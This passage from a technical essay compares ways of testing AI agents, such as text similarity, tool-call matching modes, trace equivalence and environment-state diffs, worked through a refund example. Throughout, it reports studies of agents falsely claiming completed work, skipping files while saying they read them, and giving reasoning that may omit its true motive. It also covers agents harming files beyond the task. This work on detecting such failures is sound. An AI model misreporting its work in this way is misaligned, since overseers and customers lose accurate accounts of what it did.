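Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, changed one sentence in passages from Wikipedia and asked seven models to score the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 100. When the change was an added "not" in a passage of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99 per cent of pairs at 90 or more, while the older GPT-4o scored only 16 per cent that high. Whether a cut-off of 90 would count these pairs as the same therefore depends largely on which model does the scoring.

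The high scores are reasonable as measures of overall similarity, since nearly all the sentences in such a pair are identical, but overall similarity is the wrong thing to ask about. Average scores rose with passage length for every model, so a false amount in a long, friendly closing message would probably lower the score less than the same false amount on its own. Scores also depended on the scoring instructions. One model, Gemma 4, gave negated passages an average score of 81 with the original instructions, 91 without the descriptions of the scoring bands, and 64 with a stricter rubric.

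For the refund task, a better method is to extract the amount, order and card from each message and compare them with ordinary code. A and B both give ($40, 1001, original card), and G gives ($60, 1001, original card). This works only if repeated extractions from the same message agree. When Aksoy and colleagues let Gemma 4 choose which facts to list from a passage, identical passages scored only 58 on average, because the model picked different facts each time. A short, fixed list of fields should reduce this variation.

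### Differences that exist only in text

Run G differs from run A only in what the agent told the customer. Similarly, if an agent wrongly tells a customer that the shop doesn't give refunds, the customer loses the money, but the agent may make no further calls, leaving the database just as it would be if the customer had never qualified for a refund.

False reports of completed work are the best-studied case. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs from eight model families. Among failed runs, the agent ended by claiming success in 45 per cent of airline runs and 48 per cent of retail runs, sometimes announcing refunds it had never made. In telephone support, where the user could check the phone, it did so in only 3 per cent of failed runs. This is consistent with independent checks discouraging false claims, but only one setting had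 such a check.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 recent models sets of files to review. The tasks were feasible and nothing in the prompts encouraged lying. A file counted as covered if even one line unique to it reached the agent. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 52.8 per cent of those incomplete runs it claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5 per cent it didn't mention the gap. Agents that made false claims missed 58.2 per cent of the defects planted in the files, while agents that covered every file missed 32.4 per cent. The researchers designed the tasks to make thorough reviewing hard, so these rates are probably higher than they would be on easier work.

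False claims are common in ordinary use as well. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found that 37.24 per cent contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate collection of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had retracted, 69.3 per cent overstated how far the task had succeeded. In one case, an agent said it had fixed a database error. It had edited the code, but the new code discarded every command it was supposed to run, and the user got the same error again.

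### When the transcript is wrong too

In the file-review experiment, the transcript contradicts the report, so a careful reader of the transcript can catch the falsehood. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) shows that this is not always possible. It examines what happens to a command between the agent and the program that carries it out. The command passes through several layers of software, any of which can alter it, for instance by dropping quotation marks or cutting the text at a line break. The transcript records the command the agent wrote and the result it got back, but not the altered command.

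To measure the effect, the researchers built pairs of tasks that need the same tool calls but differ in one piece of text. In the hazardous version, that text contains something that one of the layers alters, and in the control version it doesn't. They also included ten multi-line programs. Four models, three Qwen and one Hermes, attempted the tasks through six different software setups, two of which served as references. The researchers judged success by comparing the state the agent left behind with separately computed expected values. Among the 949 failed runs of the hazardous versions and the multi-line programs, agents reported 665, or 70.1 per cent, as completed.

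The researchers chose tasks that the software was likely to corrupt, so that figure is not a general rate of false reporting. False reporting was also not confined to the four models. In a second experiment, 13 models each had to save a change with a particular message containing quotation marks. All 13 wrote the correct command, but only 1 of 39 runs saved the intended message, and 19 ended with a false claim of success.

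Checking an agent's text against its tool calls is enough to catch run G, but it can miss these failures. If the software alters a correct command without returning an error, the agent's message and its recorded call can match each other but not what happened. The failure would show only in the resulting environment state.

### Does reasoning text count as behavior?

Many models write out reasoning before they act, and their reasons can differ even when everything else is the same. Suppose that in two runs the agent makes the same calls and sends the same message as in run A, but in one it reasons that the customer's agreement is required, and in the other that asking is a waste of time but someone might be checking. The customer is treated the same in both, but someone deciding whether to trust the agent with larger refunds would want to know about the second run.

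The argument for counting this difference assumes that the reasoning text reflects what drives the model, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Smyth and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that written reasoning can leave out what drove an answer. Advani reports a related problem in Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which claimed success in 79 per cent of its failed runs, the highest share of the eight model families. In its reasoning in those runs, the model argued that the action should have worked and moved on to informing the customer without checking the state of the database. This is one model on one benchmark, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

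It therefore seems best to treat reasoning text as evidence about the agent, not as part of what the agent did. If the reasoning changes a later action or message, comparing actions and messages can detect that. If it changes nothing else, two runs with different reasoning have behaved the same toward the customer. Alarming reasoning is still worth examining, because it may predict what the agent will do in other situations. Harmless-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence about the agent, because a model can leave out the reason that affected its behavior.

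### The case for ignoring text

Many testers would rather leave text out of the comparison. Exact matches were rare in Yagubyan's repeated runs, which suggests that tests on wording break constantly. Looser comparisons rely on thresholds and judges that also need testing. Ma and colleagues recommend replacing exact match with similarity scores and language-model judges, but warn that good thresholds are hard to set and that judges can be inconsistent or biased. Tool calls and database records are much easier to compare, and they capture the actions that move money.

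But the tester then misses run G, however carefully they compare everything else. The customer who expects $60 may spend money that never arrives, or come back to dispute the refund. In the programming sessions that Yang, He and colleagues studied, users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out a false claim.

The objection is a good reason not to compare wording, but it doesn't justify ignoring what the words claim. A tester can extract the few facts that matter from each message and check them within that run. Language models may now be good enough to help with this. Advani found that five older judges were poor at telling false successes from real ones. The best ranked 64 per cent of pairings correctly, and it did worse when it could see the agent's confident closing message. Yang, He and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the full report, the record of the work before it and a guide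 to common kinds of false claim. It scored 93 per cent on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points more than when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The two studies used different data, which may explain part of the difference between the older judges and the newer model.

Such a check needs the record of the refund as well as the text. A run that refunds $60 but reports $40 can end with a message identical to run A's, so no comparison of messages could distinguish the two runs.

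## Comparing tool calls by name, argument and order

A tool call has a fixed structure, so a program can compare two calls without interpreting sentences. For example, it can detect that the refund call in run E uses a different card from the one in run A. But whoever writes the program has to decide whether to compare the arguments or only the tool names, and whether the order of the calls matters.

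### Sequences, collections and matching modes

The tool-name sequence of a run lists the tools in the order the agent called them. For run A, it is get_order, get_policy, request_confirmation, issue_refund. The sequence with arguments also includes what the agent passed to each tool, so it can distinguish runs that have the same tool-name sequence. An unordered collection records the calls and how often each occurs, but not their order.

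Developers usually meet these abstractions as settings in a test library that compares a new run with a stored reference run. LangChain's *AgentEvals*, an open-source library, has four matching modes:

- Strict mode requires the same calls in the same order. It also requires the same sequence of messages, though their wording may differ.
- Unordered mode requires the same calls in any order.
- Subset mode allows only calls that occur in the reference run, but the new run may leave some out.
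- Superset mode requires every call in the reference run, but the new run may add others.

All four modes require identical arguments by default. *Evaluation Criteria*, a page in the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), describes three similar options. EXACT corresponds to strict mode and ANY_ORDER to superset mode. IN_ORDER requires the reference calls in their original order but allows other calls in between.

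With run A as the reference, these comparisons give the following results:

| Comparison | Runs it separates from A | False alarms | Harmful runs it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names in order | C, D, F | C | E, G |
| Tool names in any order | F | None | D, E, G |
| Calls with arguments in order (strict, EXACT) | C, D, E, F | C | G |
| Reference calls in order, extras allowed (IN_ORDER) | C, D, E | C | F, G |
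| Calls with arguments in any order (unordered) | E, F | None | D, G |
| No calls beyond the reference (subset) | E, F | None | D, G |
| At least the reference calls (superset, ANY_ORDER) | E | None | D, F, G |

All of these comparisons miss run G, whose calls are identical to A's. None of them handles both C and D correctly, because those that respect order reject the harmless swap of two lookups in C, and those that ignore order accept the refund before confirmation in D. LangChain recommends strict mode when a policy lookup must come before an authorization, and unordered mode when an agent is only gathering information. That advice is sensible when order matters throughout a task or not at all, but in the refund task's four calls, the two lookups can come in either order while the confirmation must come before the refund.

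The results of subset and superset tests also depend on which run is the reference. If an agent calls get_order and then stops, its run passes a subset test against A, but if the short run is the reference, A fails the same test. So neither mode defines an equivalence relation between runs, although with a fixed reference each one divides runs into those that pass and those that fail.

Subset mode can miss a serious omission because it never penalizes a missing call. LangChain suggests it for checking that an agent stays within its expected scope, and it does catch the extra read in run F. But it passes an agent that reads the order and the policy and then pays without asking for confirmation. Superset mode catches the missing confirmation but allows the extra read. Requiring a run to pass both modes is equivalent to using unordered mode.

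The libraries are more flexible about how to compare arguments. In AgentEvals, a developer can ignore a tool's arguments, compare only certain fields or write a custom rule, such as one that treats "san francisco" and "San Francisco" as equal. Setting the rule separately for each tool seems right, because the exact wording of a search query rarely matters, but which card receives a refund always does.

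However, it is easy to loosen the rule too much. Pydantic, which publishes another evaluation library, illustrates its argument check with a call to issue_refund. The example checks only the order number in the first refund call. It is meant only to explain the feature, but a developer who copied it would accept run E and miss a second refund.

### Two similarity scores

Researchers who study consistency want to know how much an agent varies, which a pass or fail can't tell them. Yagubyan uses two graded scores. Tool-sequence similarity (TSS) is the score from the earlier example of three four-call runs. For runs r and s, it is

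TSS(r, s) = 1 − d(r, s) / max(|r|, |s|),

where |r| is the number of calls in r, and d(r, s) is the edit distance between the two lists of tool names, counting insertions, deletions and substitutions. The score for a set of runs is the average over all pairs.

Argument consistency (AC) compares the first call of one run with the first call of the other, the second with the second, and so on. Let rᵢ be the set of argument names and values in the i-th call of run r, and let n be the number of steps that both runs reach. Then

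AC(r, s) = (1/n) Σᵢ |rᵢ ∩ sᵢ| / |rᵢ ∪ sᵢ|.

Each term divides the number of arguments the two calls share by the number of distinct arguments across both calls. For more than two runs, Yagubyan averages these terms over all steps and pairs of runs.

Here are the scores of the other runs against A:

| Run | TSS | AC |
|---|---|---|
| B and G | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C (harmless swap) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D (refund before confirmation) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
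| E (wrong card) | 1.0 | 0.875 |
| F (extra read) | 0.8 | 0 to 1, depending on when the extra read occurs |

Edit distance has no operation for swapping neighbors, so a swap counts as two edits. Runs C and D each contain one swap and four calls, so both score 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Run F has five calls, one of them extra, so it scores 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Run E uses the same tools in the same order and scores 1.0. Any cut-off low enough to accept the harmless run C therefore also accepts all the harmful runs.

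Using a different formula to compare names doesn't fix this. Pydantic offers a score based on the longest sequence of calls that occurs in both runs in the same order, even if other calls come in between. The score combines the share of the new run's calls and the share of the reference's calls that belong to this sequence. It is 0.75 for both C and D, 0.89 for F and 1.0 for E, which is the same ranking.

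The wrong card in run E lowers the AC score only slightly. The first three calls match and score 1 each. In the refund call, the order number and the amount match but the card does not, so the two calls share two of four distinct arguments and score 0.5. The average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875, even though the entire refund went to the wrong card. If both runs also contained sixteen identical lookups, the score would rise to 19.5/20 = 0.975. An error lowers the score less when the runs contain more matching calls, just as a false amount matters less to the score of a longer message.

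The score for run F depends on when the agent reads order 1002, even though the order's owner suffers the same breach of privacy regardless. If the agent reads it before anything else, every later call moves down one position, so no call matches the one at the same position in A, and AC is 0. If the agent reads it after the refund, the first four calls all match and the fifth has no counterpart, so AC is 1. Yagubyan acknowledges that matching calls by position mixes up changes in arguments with changes in structure.

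The score for run D has a similar problem. Yagubyan assumes that calls to different tools have no arguments in common, which gives D a score of 0.5. But request_confirmation and issue_refund both take the order number 1001. If both tools use the same name for that argument, the formula as written gives 1/3 at each of the two swapped steps and 0.67 overall. That score puts D, which issued the refund before requesting confirmation, closer to A than the run that harmlessly swapped two lookups.

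### Is variation in arguments benign?

Yagubyan's 19 tasks cover finding information, scheduling, calculation, combining several tools, and deliberately vague requests. Across 1,140 runs, TSS averaged 0.87 and AC 0.69. The six models usually chose the same tools in the same order but varied more in the arguments they passed. AC was lowest for the vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", at 0.52 compared with 0.72 for the other tasks.

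Yagubyan then scored every run for correctness. A run passed if the agent called all the necessary tools, the key arguments matched certain patterns and the final response contained the expected content. Overall, 77.1 per cent of runs passed. The pass rate was 90.2 per cent where TSS was at least 0.90, and 61.2 per cent where it was lower. AC had no significant correlation with correctness (r = 0.12, p = 0.31). Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign, because most of it is in search queries, date formats and the phrasing of messages.

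Most of the variation in arguments across these runs is probably harmless. An agent can word an email about a meeting in ten ways without doing any harm. But that doesn't mean a tester can ignore arguments, because a shop's agent could produce thousands of harmless variations and one refund to the wrong card.

The study's own test of correctness relies on arguments. In one task, the agent has to email Alice that a meeting has moved to 3 p.m. The run passes only if the recipient matches Alice's address and the body mentions the time. If Yagubyan had treated all variation in arguments as harmless, an email to the wrong person would have passed.

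There is also little reason to expect AC to track correctness closely, because it measures whether runs agree with each other. An agent that sends every refund to the same wrong card has an AC of 1, and an agent that words its searches differently each time can have a low AC even if it is always right. Some relationship is still possible, since a correlation of 0.12 with a p-value of 0.31 is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.3, close to the 0.32 that Yagubyan found for TSS.

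The bigger limitation for safety is that the study measured whether agents completed their tasks, and none of its three criteria penalizes an extra call. An agent could pass even if it emailed Alice and then sent the same message to a stranger, or looked through unrelated mail. For one of the vague requests, any run that listed the calendar events counted as having used the right tools. "Benign" here means that the variation did not noticeably reduce task success, which does not show that it harmed nobody.

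The correlation between TSS and success may still be useful, since an agent whose tool sequence changes from run to run probably deserves a closer look. But it doesn't show that making the sequence more regular would make the agent more reliable, because the tasks differ in difficulty, and a hard or unclear task could make an agent both less consistent and less successful.

Yagubyan's proposal for monitoring agents in production seems riskier. It suggests comparing only the first two calls of each run with a reference, because 60 per cent of first differences occurred in the first two steps. In the refund task, that monitor would flag the harmless run C and pass D and E, which both begin with the same two lookups as A. Agents often gather information before they act, so the early calls can vary without harm, while the payment comes near the end.

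### Which calls may change places

Strict and unordered modes handle order badly because they treat every pair of calls alike. A better method comes from the study of concurrent programs, where several processes run at once and their steps can interleave in many ways. In the 1970s, Antoni Mazurkiewicz proposed grouping equivalent sequences of steps into classes, now called Mazurkiewicz traces. A trace in this sense is the whole class, not a single run.

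The definition starts with an independence relation I, which lists the pairs of calls whose order doesn't matter. If a and b are such a pair, then

ab ≡ ba.

*Counting and Sampling Traces in Regular Languages* (2025) defines two sequences as equivalent if repeatedly swapping neighboring independent actions turns one into the other. All other pairs of actions are dependent and keep their relative order. *Resourceful Traces for Commuting Processes* (2025) starts from the dependent pairs, which it describes as actions that could interfere with each other, for example by writing to the same memory location.

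To apply this to run A, suppose that both lookups must come before the confirmation and that the confirmation must come before the refund. The two lookups are independent of each other. Four calls have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orderings, and only two of them are equivalent to A:

1. get_order, get_policy, request_confirmation, issue_refund
2. get_policy, get_order, request_confirmation, issue_refund

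These are the orders in runs A and C. Run D is in a different class because it reverses a dependent pair. If the comparison includes arguments, E and F also differ from A because E has a different refund call and F has an extra read. Comparing traces therefore raises no false alarm on the seven runs and misses only G.

This method is the same as strict comparison when every pair of calls is dependent, so that only one of the 24 orderings is equivalent to A, and the same as unordered comparison when every pair is independent, so that all 24 are. When only some pairs are dependent, the abstraction is coarser than the sequence and finer than the unordered collection.

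The result is only as good as the list of dependent pairs. If the list required only that confirmation precede the refund, 12 of the 24 orderings would count as equivalent to A. In one of them, the agent asks for confirmation, issues the refund, and only then reads the order and the policy.

*A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) calls a set of sequences trace closed if, for any two equivalent sequences, it contains both or neither. Comparing traces preserves a safety property exactly when the sequences that have the property form a trace-closed set. The confirmation property meets this condition as long as the confirmation and the refund are dependent.

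The order of two tool calls can matter even when both only read data. Suppose the shop requires agents to check a customer's identity before opening the customer's order. If the two lookups are listed as independent because neither changes anything, the comparison would treat a run that checked identity first as the same as a run that opened the order first.

This method treats two runs as different if they reach the same final state through different calls, whereas El Hamraoui and colleagues treat them as the same. Independent writes, such as edits to two unrelated files, can be reordered just as reads can.

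Dropping the reference run also avoids penalizing harmless reordering. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead check whether each call could run in the state the earlier calls left behind. A call fails if, for example, it needs an identifier the agent hasn't yet retrieved. In one test on a function-calling benchmark, agents running GPT-5.4 with an unverified plan completed 94 per cent of tasks, but only 47 per cent of their runs were executable from beginning to end.

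This check accepts any workable sequence of calls, so it is good at finding calls that rely on missing or outdated information. It would not catch run D unless the refund tool itself blocked unapproved refunds, because all of D's calls can run in the sequence the agent used, even though the shop doesn't permit that sequence.

### Finding out which calls are independent

The standard test of independence compares what each call reads and writes. Shanghooshabad (2026), in *FAOPs*, a formal theory of agent workflows, defines calls a and b as independent if

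Write(a) ∩ (Read(b) ∪ Write(b)) = ∅ and Write(b) ∩ Read(a) = ∅.

In other words, neither call writes anything that the other reads or writes. The lookups get_order and get_policy write nothing, so they pass.

Shanghooshabad adds several precautions. If nobody knows whether a call reads or writes something, it counts as a write. Two names that may lead to the same data, such as core_banking and ledger_svc, count as one. Two calls that read the same data are independent only if both see the same version, because someone else could change the data between them. These precautions make it harder to judge two runs the same, which helps avoid missed differences but risks false alarms.

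Even so, the test can give the wrong answer for run D. The call request_confirmation changes the conversation, and issue_refund changes the payment records. If the declared reads and writes cover only stored data, the calls count as independent because neither touches what the other uses, and D becomes equivalent to A. The dependency comes from the shop's rule, so somebody has to add it, for example by treating the customer's approval as data that request_confirmation writes and issue_refund reads. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) builds the rule in directly. Each call carries a declaration of its effects, and a destructive call is legal only in a turn that follows the user's confirmation.

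The confirmation's dependency on the lookups is also easy to miss, because request_confirmation(1001) contains only an order number, which the customer may have supplied. But the agent needs the order and the policy to know what refund it can offer. That information passes through the language model, which reads each result before it chooses the next call. Every call could depend on every earlier result in this way, and then no two calls could be swapped. For comparing finished runs, it seems reasonable to take the calls as given and check only whether a swap would have changed their effects or broken a rule.

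A fixed list of independent pairs may still sometimes be wrong. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) point out that whether two operations can be swapped often depends on the current state. For example, if an account holds $100, payments of $40 and $50 both succeed in either order. If it holds $60, whichever payment comes first succeeds and the other fails.

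Most available declarations are much cruder than this. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's developer state whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with outside parties. Each of these hints describes a single tool, so a developer cannot use them to state that two particular calls can be made in either order.

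Many tools lack even these hints. Trofimov and Novikov collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools from public MCP servers in July 2026, and 26.0 per cent had none of the four hints. A single publisher supplied 45.0 per cent of the tools and filled in every hint. Among tools from other publishers, 47.2 per cent had no hints.

According to a blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026), software should assume that a tool without hints may change things. Two unlabeled lookups then count as dependent, which makes run C a false alarm. A false hint can cause the opposite error, a missed difference, and is more dangerous. The same post warns that a server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway, so software should not rely on hints from servers it has no reason to trust. A careless description can mislead just as a dishonest one can, and *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world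 MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that developers explicitly disclose any changes their tools make.

Some tools don't fit the division into reads and writes. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the habits of different models on customer-service tasks, using the tool categories of τ-bench and τ²-bench. Those categories group transfer_to_human_agents with calculate as "generic", although a transfer ends the agent's part in the case and a calculation affects nobody.

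Such categories can distort a measure of caution. One habit in the study, the "pre-write confirmation rate", is the share of writes that come immediately after a read. In run D, the agent reads the policy and then pays, so the rate is 1. In run A, the call before the refund is request_confirmation. If that tool counts as generic, A's rate is 0, and the agent that asked the customer seems less careful than the one that didn't.

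Researchers can also infer dependencies instead of relying on declarations. Yang, Zhang and colleagues search each call's arguments for values that appeared in earlier results, then ask a language model whether the agent took the value from there. To avoid coincidental matches, they discard values shorter than three characters, which would exclude the 40 in the refund call. Their method would also miss the link between the refund and the customer's approval, because "yes" is not one of the refund's arguments.

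*TomasuLLM* (2026) infers dependencies while the agent works. It runs calls out of order in disposable copies of the file system and tracks which version of each file they used. If a call relied on a file that turns out to have changed, the system runs that call again. This finds undeclared dependencies, but only those that involve files, so it misses any that come from a rule about permission.

All of these methods assume that calls took effect in the order they were logged, which can be wrong when an agent issues several calls at once. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes an error in which an agent's writes take effect in a different order from the one it intended. Compensating afterwards may not help if one of the writes was a payment or an email. If a harness sent the confirmation request and the refund at the same moment, the log could list them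 in A's order even though the refund went through first. A log that records when each call finished would show the difference.

### Calls that every agent has to make

Two agents can make many of the same calls just because the task requires them. For example, any agent that completes a refund has to call issue_refund. Including such calls in a similarity score raises the score for every pair of agents and makes real differences harder to see.

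Yang, Zhang and colleagues faced this problem when they looked for signs of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. They worried that distilled models would share their teacher's faults, making it less safe than it seems to use one model to check another. They compared 18 models from eight providers with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 150 tasks.

For each task, they call a tool mandatory if every model that succeeded used it, and optional if only some of them did. In a flight cancellation, every successful model has to call cancel_reservation, but only some also call get_reservation_details to double-check. The agreement between two models is then

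agreement = optional tools that both use or both skip / all optional tools.

Suppose every successful model in the refund task calls get_order, request_confirmation and issue_refund, but only some call get_policy. If one successful model calls get_policy and another doesn't, their agreement is 75 per cent across all four tools but 0 per cent on get_policy, the only optional one.

Counting mandatory tools had a large effect in the actual data. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 66.7 per cent of optional tools, but on 82.5 per cent when mandatory tools were included. Across three models from providers other than Sonnet's, counting mandatory tools raised agreement by an average of 12.2 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.1, from the same provider as Sonnet, scored 87.5 per cent either way, so its lead over Gemini 3 Pro shrank from 20.8 points to 5.0 when mandatory tools were included.

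The researchers tested their approach on a known case of distillation by training a small Qwen model on 200 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They combined the agreement on optional tools with two measures of how a model orders its calls and reuses their results. On this combined score, the Qwen model's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek-R1, whose runs were not used in training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. A general measure based on edit distance between graphs of the calls rose by about the same amount for both, from 0.42 to 0.65 for Claude and from 0.39 to 0.59 for DeepSeek-R1. It showed that the Qwen model had become more like competent agents in general, but barely distinguished Claude from DeepSeek-R1.

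The experiment involved only one student, and agreement on optional tools contributed less than the combined score suggests. That agreement rose by 0.05 toward Claude and fell by 0.17 toward DeepSeek-R1. Most of the combined score's increase toward Claude came from how the student reused the results of earlier calls.

The same problem makes Yagubyan's average TSS of 0.87 hard to interpret. One of the tasks is to schedule a meeting with a known person at a known time, which takes one call to create_calendar_event. Any two competent agents would probably score 1.0 on it. Yagubyan's figures compare runs of the same model, so a useful baseline would be the similarity between runs of different models on the same tasks. If that were also about 0.87, the score would reflect the tasks more than the consistency of any one agent.

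Leaving out mandatory calls, though, can remove the ones that matter for safety. Every successful agent calls issue_refund, so a comparison of optional tools omits the one call that moves money. Even if the comparison included that call, it would miss the wrong card in run E because it uses only tool names.

The word "mandatory" can also mislead, because the definition depends on what counts as success. If the success check reads only the database, an agent can pass by refunding the right amount to the right card without requesting confirmation. Once a single model does that, request_confirmation becomes optional by this definition, even though the shop's policy requires it.

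## Comparing changes to the environment

The same tool call can have different effects. For example, a call to refund an order normally pays the customer, but it fails if the shop has already refunded that order. Comparing the changes to the environment reveals this difference and leaves out harmless variation in the steps the agent took.

### Final states, differences and transitions

There are three common ways to describe what a run did to its environment. The final state is a snapshot of the databases, files and mailboxes at the end of the run. The state difference is the set of changes between snapshots taken before and after the run. The transition sequence lists the individual changes in the order they happened.

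Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, compute state differences for databases. They built working copies of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar, and gave agents 224 tasks to do in them. Each record has a primary key, an identifier that stays the same when the record's other contents change. If S₀ is the snapshot from before the run and S₁ the one from after it, the difference has three parts:

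- Added: records whose key occurs only in S₁.
- Deleted: records whose key occurs only in S₀.
- Modified: pairs of records, one from each snapshot, with the same key but different contents.

For run A, the difference is one added record, a refund of $40 for order 1001 to the original card.

When all runs start from the same state, the final state and the difference contain the same information, because anyone who knows the starting state can work out one from the other. This fails when starting states vary. Suppose a tester runs the agent in a live shop on Monday and again on Tuesday. The final databases differ because other customers placed orders in between, although both runs added the same refund. Final states can also match when the differences don't. If a file is missing at the end of two runs, one agent may have deleted it while the other never had it.

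In a live system, the difference also includes whatever other people changed during the run. Pysklo and colleagues avoid this by starting every run in a fresh, isolated copy of the services.

The transition sequence lists the difference between the states before and after each call, and omits calls that change nothing. For runs with the same starting state, this sequence is finer than the overall difference, because the transitions determine the overall difference but not the other way round. Suppose an agent puts a confidential file in a public folder and removes it ten minutes later. The overall difference is empty, but the sequence has two transitions, and someone may have copied the file while it was public. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, counts harm of this kind even if the agent later restores the original state.

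A tester can also compute transitions from the log. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. It reduces each successful write in the log to five facts: the tool, the action, the record it targeted, the fields it changed, and whether it reached anyone outside the workspace. A program then applies the writes in order to the starting state to get the final state.

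Replaying the log is convenient because anyone can do it without a live environment, but it depends on the log being accurate. The method also skips failed calls, which is safe only if those calls change nothing. *HERA* (2026), which generates test environments for agents, checks its tools for partial updates after failed calls. If a refund tool moves the money and then returns an error, comparing snapshots shows the payment, but a replay omits it. Snapshots would also reveal the corrupted commands that Yang, Li and colleagues studied, where the log recorded the command the agent wrote instead of the one that ran.

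### What the differences show for runs D, E and F

| Run | Final state and difference | Transition sequence | What would reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (refund before confirmation) | Same as A | Same as A | Confirmations in the database, with their order |
| E (wrong card) | Different from A | Different from A | The card in the refund record |
| F (extra read) | Same as A | Same as A | A log of the records the agent read |

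Runs B and C also change the database exactly as A does, so these comparisons raise no false alarms on the seven runs. But they catch only run E and miss the false message in G as well.

Comparing changes doesn't distinguish run D from run A because the shop's database stores refunds but not confirmations. If it stored both, A and D would each add one confirmation and one refund. Their differences would still be equal, since a set of changes has no order, but their transition sequences would list the two changes in opposite orders.

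Even run E can be distinguished from run A only because the refund record includes the card. The five facts in *Task Success Is Not Enough* include which fields a write changed but not their new values, so they could be identical for A and E. That benchmark separately checks whether the final state meets the user's request, and that check would have to detect the wrong card.

### Normalizing identifiers and timestamps

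Raw differences would rarely match, even for two harmless runs. A database typically gives each new refund a random identifier and records the time, so the records that runs A and B add would have different identifiers and times. Normalization removes these accidental details before the comparison.

The easiest way to compare changes to the environment is to ignore certain fields. Pysklo and colleagues allow each task to specify fields to ignore, such as `updated_at`, the time of a record's last change. *AgentSkiller* (2026), a system that generates training tasks for agents, compares changes relative to the starting state so that random identifiers don't cause false alarms.

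Ignoring identifiers can lose information about how records are connected. Suppose an agent issues two refunds and attaches an explanatory note to each. Without the identifiers, a run that attached both notes to the right refunds would look the same as one that mixed them up. It is safer to treat two sets of changes as equal if some one-to-one renaming of the new identifiers turns one into the other, because this ignores the random characters in the identifiers but still requires the connections to match.

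The renaming should cover only identifiers that the run itself created. Order 1001 and the customer's card existed before the run, and replacing their identifiers with placeholders would hide the differences that matter. A rule that ignored every field whose name ends in "id" could easily discard a field called card_id and make run E look the same as run A.

If the shop stored confirmations along with their times, the state difference would be enough to catch run D, because the refund's time would be earlier than the confirmation's. Deleting all timestamps would remove that evidence. Replacing each timestamp with its rank would keep it, because the confirmation comes first in A and the refund comes first in D. Ranks do not preserve the length of the gap, so they cannot show whether a run followed a rule like the one Kekatos and colleagues tested, which allows an export only within 24 hours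 of consent. They can also cause false alarms when two unrelated changes happen in a different order.

The environment state often includes free text, such as sent emails and notes on tickets, which is harder to normalize. Two harmless runs may word these differently, so anyone comparing states still has to decide how to treat differences in wording.

A tester who compares a run with a list of expected changes must also decide how to treat changes that aren't on the list. Pysklo and colleagues fail a run if it makes any change that is neither expected nor confined to ignored fields. *AgentSkiller* requires all the expected changes but allows additional valid ones. If an agent refunded the $40 and also sent the customer a $10 voucher, the first rule would flag the voucher, while the second would flag it only if it didn't count as valid. For safety, the stricter rule seems the better default,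 because it can flag harms that nobody thought to list. It will also flag routine bookkeeping writes, so *Task Success Is Not Enough* makes a small exception for them.

### Choosing which stores to watch

A state difference covers only the stores that someone chose to include. *Planarian* (2026), a system for saving and restoring agents' environments, counts local files, running processes and the state of external network services as environment state. Few testers can take a snapshot of all three, and a harmful change may be in the part they leave out.

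In an example from *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a script that appends one text file to another and doesn't add the same content again if run twice. The agent meets the second requirement by emptying the source file. A tester who looked only at the combined file would see no difference from a harmless run.

Chen and colleagues wrote a test for one specific harm in each of 150 tasks. On average, the agents completed 95 per cent of the tasks, but only 37 per cent without causing that harm. The researchers had searched for wordings that led a weaker agent to cause harm, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. Someone also had to predict each harm to write its test, whereas a diff of the whole file system would have shown the emptied file without any prediction.

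Checking the whole project folder is a natural compromise for coding agents, but it misses changes made elsewhere. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits and found that 42 per cent involved harm outside the project, including to system files and users' personal files. If an agent deletes someone's photographs while fixing a program, the project folder may show no sign of it.

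Effects on other people are also easy to leave out. Pysklo and colleagues exclude notifications from their copied services because the agent can't see them and they don't affect whether it completes a task. That is reasonable for measuring ability, but it could hide harm. In one task in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a user asks the agent to move a meeting that includes people from outside the company. Sending those people new invitations counts as an unauthorized change because the user didn't ask for it.

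Including more stores produces more false alarms, because caches, temporary files and system logs change on almost every run. The tester can stop these alarms by excluding the stores that cause them, but each exclusion is a guess that no harm can occur there. A clean result therefore applies only to the stores the tester watched. *V³AST-Bench* explicitly limits each of its detectors in this way, and it does not treat missing evidence as a sign of safety.

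### Why reads leave no mark

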